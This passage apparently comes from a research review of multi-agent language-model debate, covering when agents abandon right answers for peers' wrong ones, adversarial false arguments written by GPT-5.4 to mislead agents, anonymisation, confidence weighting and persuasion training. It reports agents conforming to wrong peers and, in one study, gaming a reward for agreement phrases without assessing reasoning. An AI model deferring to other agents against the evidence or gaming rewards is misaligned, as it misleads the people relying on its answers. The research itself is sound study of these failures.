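Even the corrected comparison is biased in the agents' favour, because right answers tend to have more support from peers. Three of the four peers agreed with the agent's first answer in 52% of the cases where it was right, but in only 29% of the 920 where it was wrong. Agents with more support change their answers less often, so they kept some right answers because peers shared them. The next table therefore separates the rates by how many peers agreed with the agent's first answer.

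| Peers who agree | Harmful, answers only | Beneficial, answers only | Harmful, with reasoning | Beneficial, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| One | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| Two | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| Three | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |
| Standardised | 24.4% | 33.1% | 32.1% | 40.4% |

The last row applies both sets of rates to the same mix of support. In that mix, 11.6% of agents have no peer who agrees, 19.2% have one, 25.8% have two and 43.5% have three. For harmful changes with answers only, the calculation is

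0.116 × 68.4 + 0.192 × 41.6 + 0.258 × 22.4 + 0.435 × 6.3 ≈ 24.4

Standardising for support reduces the advantage of beneficial over harmful adoption from 17.8 points to 8.8 (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 13.4), so differences in support account for about half the apparent advantage.

The row for three agreeing peers helps explain the rest. Each of these agents saw three answers that matched its own and one that didn't. The dissenter changed 18.9% of wrong answers when it was right, but only 6.3% of right answers when it was wrong. The agents can't have relied on the count alone, since it was the same in both cases. They may have recognised the right answer when a peer gave it, or they may have held their wrong answers less firmly. They can't have judged the dissenter's reasoning, because they didn't see it.

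### What the peers' reasoning adds

When agents saw their peers' reasoning, the standardised rate of harmful adoption rose by 7.7 points and that of beneficial adoption by 7.3. The agents switched more often but were no better at distinguishing right peers from wrong ones.

The increase came mainly where peers outnumbered the agent. Wynn and colleagues had found that agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it. Hao and colleagues' stable agents abandoned such answers 68.4% of the time when they saw only their peers' answers, and 95.9% when they also saw the reasoning. A lone right peer corrected 18.9% of wrong answers without reasoning and 14.8% with it. The drop may be due to chance, but agents that assessed arguments well should have corrected more answers when they could see the peer's reasoning.

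The prompt may be part of the problem, because it shows the agent its own previous answer but not the reasoning behind it. The only agent with the right answer therefore reads four arguments for other answers and none for its own. A fairer test of judgement would include the agent's own reasoning in the prompt.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral et al., 2026) separated answers from reasoning more directly by measuring how far each part of a peer's message shifted a model's preference from its own answer to the peer's. With Qwen3.5-9B, the bare answer multiplied the odds in favour of the peer's answer by about 1.8, and the reasoning without its final answer line multiplied them by about 3.7. The separation is imperfect because a rationale usually reveals its answer before the last line. The result shows that the model responds to more than a count of votes, but not that it responds more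 strongly to good reasoning than to bad.

For the group as a whole, GPT-4o gained nothing from its peers' reasoning. The first column of this table covers the 1,040 questions on which agents disagreed, and the other two cover all 4,900.

| Condition | Individual accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
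| Peers' answers only | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Reading peers' reasoning made individual agents 3.7 points more accurate than reconsidering alone, but it did not change the accuracy of the vote and used 57% more tokens. Relative to reconsidering alone, it corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. The confidence interval for the difference in vote accuracy runs from −0.59 to +0.59 points. Votes could change only on the 1,040 disputed questions, where that interval is equivalent to nearly 3 points either way, so a modest benefit or loss remains possible.

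In another experiment, Hao and colleagues used the answer key to choose the peers' answers. They took 250 wrong first answers that agents had not changed when working alone, and showed each agent four peers' answers without reasons.

| Peers with the right answer | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| One | 14.0% |
| Two | 61.2% |
| Three | 89.2% |

The agents, questions and first answers were the same in every row, so instability can't explain these differences. In the first two rows, three peers shared a wrong answer, and only the fourth peer's answer changed. An agent that always took the most common answer would have scored 0% in both of those rows and 100% in the last. GPT-4o came fairly close to these scores, though a single correct peer helped it somewhat.

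### False reasons and empty reasons

Hao and colleagues tested how agents respond to bad arguments by showing them one peer with a wrong answer and varying how the peer presented it. The peer gave only the answer, asserted that it was correct, added empty reasoning, or gave a plausible false argument about the question. The empty reasoning consisted of statements such as that the option fits the overall context, with no attempt to solve the problem. GPT-5.4 wrote the false arguments.

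In all 500 cases, the prompt told the agent that its own previous answer was the right one. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were right.

| What the peer gives | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 32.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| Assertion | 34.6% | 73.2% | 59.8% |
| Empty reasoning | 20.8% | 85.8% | 60.0% |
| Plausible false argument | 10.8% | 59.6% | 40.8% |

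Compared with the assertion, empty reasoning made GPT-4o adopt the wrong answer 13.4 points more often and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 12.0 points less often. For Qwen3-Plus the difference was only 1.4 points. The plausible false argument persuaded all three models more often than the empty reasoning did, by 8.8 points for GPT-4o, 25.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 18.0 for Qwen3-Plus. A model that responds to an argument's content can therefore still judge badly, because it may follow a detailed argument and miss the mistake in it.

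GPT-4o's very low scores don't reliably show how easily it yields to a peer. The prompt assigned it the right answer as its first answer, but its real first answer was right in only 253 of the 500 cases. In another 193, its real first answer was the peer's wrong answer, so it may have been returning to its own view. Hao and colleagues also chose cases linked to susceptibility, so the rates don't describe ordinary debates. The four presentations also differ in length and style, which may explain part of their effect.

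An analysis of 145 selected cases shows why the choice of sample matters. In all of them, GPT-4o had kept its assigned right answer both alone and after seeing a peer's answer. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 29.7% of the time when the peer's answer came with empty reasoning, and 54.5% of the time when it came with a false argument. The researchers then retested the same cases with new calls and somewhat different prompts and materials. This time GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 45.5% of the time after seeing the bare answer, 48.3% with the assertion, 50.3% with empty reasoning and 72.4% with a false argument. GPT-4o did not reliably resist the peer's answer in cases where it had resisted before, and most of the apparent effect of empty reasoning disappeared. The false argument still raised wrong choices by 22.1 points over empty reasoning.

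### Preventing harmful changes without an answer key

Hao and colleagues tried to predict which agents would abandon correct answers and to prevent them from doing so. The best predictors were the number of peers who agreed with the agent and the size of the largest group behind a wrong answer. The agent's confidence added little. The researchers told the 294 agents at highest risk to change their answer only if they could identify a concrete reason why it was wrong and another was better. Harmful adoption fell from 52.7% to 39.1%, and accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.1%.

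However, the researchers had used the answer key to select only agents whose initial answers were correct. In such a group, any instruction that discourages agents from changing their answers improves accuracy, and an agent that never changed its answer would score 100%.

A next experiment repeated this without the answer key, giving the same instruction to the fifth of all agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Only 19.4% of these agents had started with the right answer. In the paper's earlier version, the instruction reduced peer adoption by 9.0 points, including a 2.1-point fall in beneficial adoption. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. The revised paper also reports that the instruction reduces both beneficial and harmful adoption, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

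Predicting that an agent will switch is much easier than predicting that the switch will be a mistake. Hao and colleagues measure both predictions with AUROC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. Their predictor, which used only information available without the answer key, scored 0.80 for any adoption of a peer's answer but 0.66 for harmful adoption.

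Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, gives a simple reason for this difficulty. A change is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so blocking only harmful changes requires knowing whether the first answer was right. Across six model families, the best signals of a model's own correctness had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89. Altering the models' internal activity along a direction associated with being correct changed how often they revised their answers, but harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together.

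Hu's models received only a summary of how many peers chose another answer and sometimes how confident those peers were. In a debate, a peer's argument can reveal an error that the agent could not have noticed before. The limit therefore depends on the information the agent has when it decides, and training might help the agent use it better.

### A test for debate-trained models

These four studies tested models that had not been trained specifically for debate. In self-debate reinforcement learning, corrections nearly doubled after training, but the agents always read full solutions by peers with the same training. Applying the controls above to these trained agents could show what the training changed.

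The test would compare three versions of a model: the original, one trained for debate, and one with as much training on single answers. The last version shows whether any improvement comes from extra practice at solving problems. The procedure would be:

1. Collect first answers from all three versions and keep the questions on which they gave the same answer, including both right and wrong answers.
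2. Have each version reconsider alone several times, with the wording of the debate prompt, to measure its instability.
3. Show each version the same four peers' answers without reasons. On some questions three peers have the right answer, and on others only one does.
4. Repeat this with a sound rationale for the right answer, with a plausible false rationale for the wrong answer, and with both. The agent's own rationale appears in every condition.
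5. Run complete debates between copies of each version and record the vote before and after.

Comparing models only on questions where they gave the same first answer avoids comparing one model's hard questions with another's easy ones. Hao and colleagues did this with 14,055 cases that GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had both answered correctly. When three peers gave the same wrong answer and one gave the right answer, GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer 5.1% of the time and Qwen3-Plus did so 2.9% of the time. This selection leaves out questions that only the trained model can answer, so researchers should also report results on all questions.

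The rationales need to match in length and style. Another control could use equally long rationales for unrelated problems, as in *The Cost of Consensus*. Wrong solutions written by the original model would be more realistic than arguments written to deceive, though both are useful.

For each condition, the researchers would report the harmful rate among right first answers and the beneficial rate among wrong first answers for which some peer was right. They would break both rates down by peer support and compare them with the changes that occur without peers. The next table shows how a trained model would differ from the original in the most informative cases.

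| What training taught | One right peer with a sound rationale | Three wrong peers with false rationales | Effect of removing the rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Adopts the right answer more often | Adopts the wrong answer less often | The improvement shrinks |
| Deference to the majority | Adopts the right answer no more often, or less | Adopts the wrong answer more often | Little change |
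| Stubbornness | Adopts the right answer less often | Adopts the wrong answer less often | Little change |

Testing an agent when only one peer is right separates judgement from deference to the majority. When the majority is right, both lead the agent to the right answer. But accepting more corrections from a lone right peer is not enough to show better judgement. A model that had learned to trust any detailed argument would also accept more of these corrections, but it would accept more false arguments too. A model that had only become better at mathematics would improve when reconsidering alone, and removing its peers' rationales would make little difference.

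The results could also be mixed. In an invented example, training raises beneficial adoption from 38% to 50% and harmful adoption from 20% to 30%. The net effect would depend on how often the agent and its peers each start with the right answer, so the same model could help one group and harm another.

The test would need many more questions than a mathematics competition provides. Researchers would need about 900 stable right answers in each of two independent groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful adoption from 20% to 15%. Asking both models the same questions could reduce that number. Several agents' answers to one question aren't independent evidence, because the question's difficulties tend to affect them all.

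The test has to include the vote because individual gains can disappear in it, as they did with GPT-4o. Unanimous wrong answers also matter to anyone who treats agreement as a sign of reliability. In Batra and colleagues' experiments with three open models, debate raised accuracy by about one point or less over the first vote, but it made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than reconsidering alone did. On the 291 programs that Shu followed through three rounds, unanimous wrong verdicts rose from 8 to 22, although the majority made slightly fewer mistakes overall.

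### Behaviour and its internal cause

A model that passes this test responds differently to sound and unsound arguments in the cases tested. It might be checking the steps, or it might be using one of the shortcuts described earlier, such as solving the problem again or relying on features of the writing. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by changing one crucial step in a rationale while keeping its answer, length and style the same. A model that checks the steps should respond to the change, but so might one that has only learned to spot that kind of mistake.

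A model's explanation for changing its answer also doesn't show whether it corrected an error or deferred to its peers. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer in debate, this immediate answer matched the new one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when it changed its answer after reconsidering alone. The other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction. In many cases, then, the model had settled on its new answer before it wrote any reasoning.

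A model can process an argument while reading it, so an early decision isn't necessarily deference. But in the same experiments, the label on a message affected the model's answer even when the text stayed the same. When Batra and colleagues labelled a peer's response as the agent's own previous response, the odds in favour of its answer roughly doubled for Qwen3.5-9B and rose by a factor of about 3.7 for Gemma-4-E4B. Hu trained a classifier to distinguish harmful revisions from beneficial ones using the models' stated reasons, and it did no better than chance.

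## Methods for resisting wrong peers while accepting right ones

When Hao and colleagues told at-risk agents to change their answers only for a concrete reason, the agents adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. A more useful method would reduce the adoption of wrong answers while preserving most of the adoption of right ones. Researchers have tried this by training models on persuasion toward both right and wrong answers, and by changing what agents read during a debate.

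### Training on good and bad persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, made an early attempt with persuasion-balanced training. It turns trivia questions into training examples as follows:

1. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answer a question independently. Without this step, the second model usually adopted the first one's answer.
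2. The models then take turns. A model whose turn it is to persuade writes one reply that relies on logic, one that appeals to emotion and one that claims credibility. A model whose turn it is to respond writes an accepting reply and a resistant one. Each reply starts a new branch, so the result is a tree of possible conversations.
3. A branch ends when the two models agree, or after four turns.
4. Each reply gets one point if its answer is right, plus the scores of all the replies to it.
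5. When two replies to the same message give different answers, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred example.

In the paper's illustration, one agent suggests Paul McCartney and the other insists on the right answer, Shirley Bassey. The second agent's reply scores well because it leads to two more right answers.

Adding the scores instead of averaging them could sometimes favour the wrong reply. If an agent with a wrong answer accepts a correction, the two agree, the branch ends and the reply scores 1. If the agent rejects it, its reply scores 0, but its partner may then give the right answer in three different ways, which brings the total to 3.

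Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models on a balanced mix of resisting and accepting examples, using both imitation of the preferred replies and direct preference optimisation. They also trained models on only one kind of example. In half of their test cases, the model starts with a right answer and is given an argument for a wrong one. In the other half, it starts with a wrong answer and is given an argument for the right one. A model that always gives way, or never does, therefore scores 50% overall.

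| Model | Training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| | Resistance only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| | Acceptance only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| | Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| | Resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| | Acceptance only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
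| | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Balanced training made both models much less likely to abandon right answers, without clearly making them accept fewer corrections. Mistral-7B kept 53.0% of its right answers, up from 25.3%. It accepted 59.2% of corrections, down from 65.6%, but that drop is about as large as the variation between training runs.

Resistance-only training made the models reject most corrections. The larger model even kept fewer of its right answers, probably because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Acceptance-only training hardly improved acceptance of corrections, except in the larger model.

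A test of resistance alone would not have shown this damage. When an adversary argued for false claims, the untrained 70-billion-parameter model adopted them 60.8% of the time, compared with 22.7% after balanced training and 15.1% after resistance-only training.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined when the trained 8-billion-parameter model switches to the other agent's answer. They could predict its decision 95.9% of the time from the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the other agent's. How confident either agent sounded made no significant difference. The model therefore seems to choose the answer it finds more plausible rather than defer to the other agent, but this doesn't show that it checks arguments. A model can often recognise the answer to a trivia question it failed to recall, but the answer to a long calculation is harder to recognise.

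### Teams of stronger and weaker models

To test the method in debate, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired the 70-billion-parameter model with the untrained 8-billion-parameter one. Both models answered independently, and then the one that went first spoke again, so it was the first to face a contrary view. With two untrained models, accuracy on trivia questions was 8.7 points lower when the stronger model went first, because the weaker one often persuaded it to abandon right answers.

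Balanced training of the stronger model raised the team's average accuracy across both speaking orders from 71.7% to 74.2% and removed most of the difference between the two orders. But when the trained model went first, its final accuracy was still 2.1 points lower than when it answered alone.

On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, the untrained team scored 78.5% with the weaker model first and 73.2% with the stronger one first. With the trained model, the scores were 77.7% and 78.5%, respectively. Training made the team's accuracy depend less on speaking order but didn't raise its best score.

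Self-debate reinforcement learning later used a similar balance, since its randomly ordered pairs reward switching answers and keeping them equally often. Du and colleagues suspected that models give in to peers because they are trained to be helpful to users. Kumarappan and Mujoo, in *Not Just RLHF*, report that base models from four families abandon right answers in the same pattern as their instruction-tuned versions, and that the later training partly reduces the problem. They trace this behavior to a few middle layers that combine how a message is framed with how strongly the peers agree. If framing matters that much, changing the debate prompt might help.

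### Hiding who wrote which answer

A standard debate prompt tells an agent which solution is its own and which came from a peer. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) replaced these labels with "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2", in random order. They call the method "response anonymisation".

One study tested groups of five copies of the same model, in which each agent reads one peer's response. When the two disagree, conformity is how often the agent switches to the peer's answer, and obstinacy is how often it keeps its own.

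| Model and test set | Conformity / obstinacy, labelled | Conformity / obstinacy, anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medicine | 80.0% / 19.2% | 51.2% / 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | 61.8% / 38.2% | 50.9% / 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 54.3% / 39.2% | 39.2% / 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B, word problems | 23.3% / 53.5% | 30.2% / 45.9% |

To interpret the gap between the two rates, Choi and colleagues extended their earlier counting model to give the agent's own answer and the peer's answer different weights:

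conformity − obstinacy = [(counts for peer's answer − counts for own answer) + (peer's weight − own weight)] ÷ new total count

Anonymisation makes the weights equal, so the change in the gap measures the effect of the labels. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and test set, the labels favoured the peer.

A gap near zero doesn't show that agents have started to weigh arguments. Copies of one model write both solutions, and the agent can't tell which is its own, so the expected gap is zero even if the agent chooses at random. By the same reasoning, the 16-point gap that remains for Llama is probably due to chance.

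Choi and colleagues found that anonymisation reduced harmful changes proportionally more than beneficial ones in most of their tests. For Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions, it reduced the rate of changes from right to wrong by 64.3% and the rate of corrections by 14.9%, both in relative terms.

This could still happen if the model merely became less willing to follow its peers. In a hypothetical example, suppose a labelled agent adopts a right peer's answer 95% of the time and a wrong peer's answer 53% of the time. Dividing both odds of adoption by 4.7 lowers the rates to 80% and 19%, relative falls of about 16% and 64%. These nearly match the reported falls, although the agent is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

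Reducing a bias can still help. If the agent in this example starts out right in half of these disagreements, it now resolves about 80% of them correctly instead of 71%. A copy's answer is as likely to be right as the agent's own, so the agent has no reason to favour the copy. However, overall debate accuracy hardly changed in the experiments. Choi and colleagues had expected this because, in their theory, identical agents keep the same expected accuracy however they weight their own and each other's answers.

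One of their examples shows the kind of mistake that anonymisation can prevent. A baby has persistent diarrhoea after an intestinal infection, and a Llama agent chose the right answer, a temporary shortage of the enzyme that digests lactose. Its peer also argued that lactose was the problem, but then selected the option for fructose intolerance. The agent switched to the peer's option in the labelled debate but kept the right answer in the anonymous one.

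The labels may not be the only cause, because the standard prompt also tells the agent to update its answer by considering the other agents' opinions, whereas the anonymous prompt tells it to consider its own opinion as well. This might help explain why Batra and colleagues found the opposite bias with other models, which favoured a response more when it was labelled as their own.

Anonymity could also hide useful information about expertise. Choi and colleagues assigned some agents the role of doctor and others the role of general assistant. Anonymisation reduced conformity to each by a third. But both kinds of agent were about 80% accurate, so following the doctor would have had little benefit.

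### When confidence helps

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add information about peers instead of hiding it. Each agent gives its answer with a confidence score from 0 to 10. Their theory also builds on the counting model, but each peer's answer adds the peer's confidence to the count instead of one.

Suppose an undecided agent starts with counts (2, 2) and reads five answers, with confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

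| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Belief when every answer adds one | Belief when confidence sets the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident right minority | Two at 0.9 | Three at 0.4 | 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44 | 3.8 ÷ 7 = 0.54 |
| Confident wrong minority | Three at 0.4 | Two at 0.9 | 5 ÷ 9 = 0.56 | 3.2 ÷ 7 = 0.46 |

Confidence lets the minority win both when it is right, which corrects the agent, and when it is wrong, which misleads the agent. If the two cases were equally common, the gains and losses would cancel out.

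On average, weighting by confidence helps if agents are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. If agents have accuracy p, the share of all their confidence that goes to right answers is

p × confidence when right ÷ [p × confidence when right + (1 − p) × confidence when wrong]

If accuracy is 60% and confidence averages 0.8 when right and 0.5 when wrong, right answers hold 0.48 ÷ 0.68, or about 71%, of the total confidence, and expected belief in the right answer rises. If confidence is the same either way, their share is 60% and expected belief doesn't change, as in the martingale result. Confidence can therefore help even when it is inaccurate in absolute terms, as long as it is higher on average for right answers. A model whose confidence averages 0.9 when right and 0.8 when wrong is probably overconfident, but weighting by its confidence still favours right answers.

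The models barely met this condition before training. On difficult questions, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Training raised the AUROC to 0.75, and raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.64 to 0.76. In *The Cost of Consensus*, agents without such training also shared their confidence, but debate did worse than self-correction in the main comparison.

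The training uses GRPO with a reward based on the logarithm of the stated confidence if the answer is right, and of one minus the confidence if it is wrong. The expected reward is highest when a model reports its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, reporting 0.7 gives an expected reward of −0.61 before scaling, while reporting 0.9 gives −0.76. Zhu and colleagues then trained the models on debate prompts, with an added reward for right answers, to teach them to use their peers' confidence as well as state their own.

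### Starting from different answers

Confidence can't help a group choose the right answer if no debater has given it. Zhu and colleagues therefore sampled ten first answers and chose five that included as many distinct answers as possible. This raised the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama.

The selection also removes information about popularity. If six of the ten answers are right and the other four are all different, the chosen five contain one right answer and four wrong ones. Agents then have to recognise the right answer without a majority to follow. Such cases must be uncommon, because the chosen five contained on average 1.6 different answers for Qwen and 2.3 for Llama.

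The next table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks, calculated from the published scores. Debates had five agents and five rounds.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among five | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate with diverse first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Diverse answers, trained for correctness only | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
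| Confidence training and diverse answers | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Selecting diverse answers raised the accuracy of ordinary debate from below that of the vote to slightly above it. Part of that gain may come from having ten samples to choose from, so a vote among all ten would be a fairer baseline. With diverse answers, adding the confidence reward to training for correctness raised accuracy by another 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

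Zhu and colleagues also used Qwen to run ordinary and confidence-trained debates that started from the same first answers. The trained agents corrected more wrong answers and kept more right ones. This is the desired pattern, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of sharing confidence from that of training on right answers. It also doesn't include agents that reconsider alone.

The text of these debates isn't good evidence that agents judge their peers' reasoning either. During training, agents began to give only a final answer and stopped discussing what their peers had said. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues added a reward for phrases such as "I agree", "convinced" and "skeptical", but an agent could earn it without assessing any reasoning.

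### Rewriting the question

Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, think that agents often fail because the question is unclear, and then copy each other instead of resolving the confusion. Their system, ConsensAgent, watches for three signs of trouble:

- Most agents repeat their previous answers without reaching agreement.
- Most agents swap answers with each other.
- Agents adopt a peer's answer with an explanation that closely resembles the peer's.

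When one of these occurs, a fine-tuned GPT-4o rewrites the question and the agents try again. To create the rewriter's training data, Pitre and colleagues had another copy of GPT-4o read earlier debates and the right answers, identify problems with the questions and propose new versions. They kept the versions that worked best. During testing, the rewriter sees only the original question.

A mixed group of Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o agents scored higher with ConsensAgent than with ReConcile, an earlier debate method, on all six test sets. On KITAB, where the task is to list items that satisfy several constraints, accuracy was 80% with ConsensAgent and 66% with ReConcile. On grade-school word problems, it was 96% and 93%. Without the rewriting, ConsensAgent scored 63% on KITAB and 88% on the word problems. Each test used only 100 questions.

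ConsensAgent's rewritten questions may improve accuracy by giving hints. One original question was whether it is ethical to put metal pieces into a washing machine. The rewritten version includes instructions to consider damage to the machine and whether the act was careless, which points towards the expected answer, "unethical". The rewritten questions averaged about 100 words, up from 30. For groups of small Llama or Mistral agents, ConsensAgent also adds help from a much stronger model. Giving the rewritten questions to a single agent would show how much of the gain depends on debate.

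Pitre and colleagues report that sycophancy fell by 7% to 30%, but their main results don't separate harmful adoption from beneficial adoption. Agents also agreed sooner after the rewriting, which gave them fewer chances to copy. Yao and colleagues object that the approach treats sycophancy as purely negative, although willingness to follow others can help an agent adopt a right answer. The test for copying has a related weakness, because an agent that checks a peer's sound solution and accepts it may well explain it in similar words.
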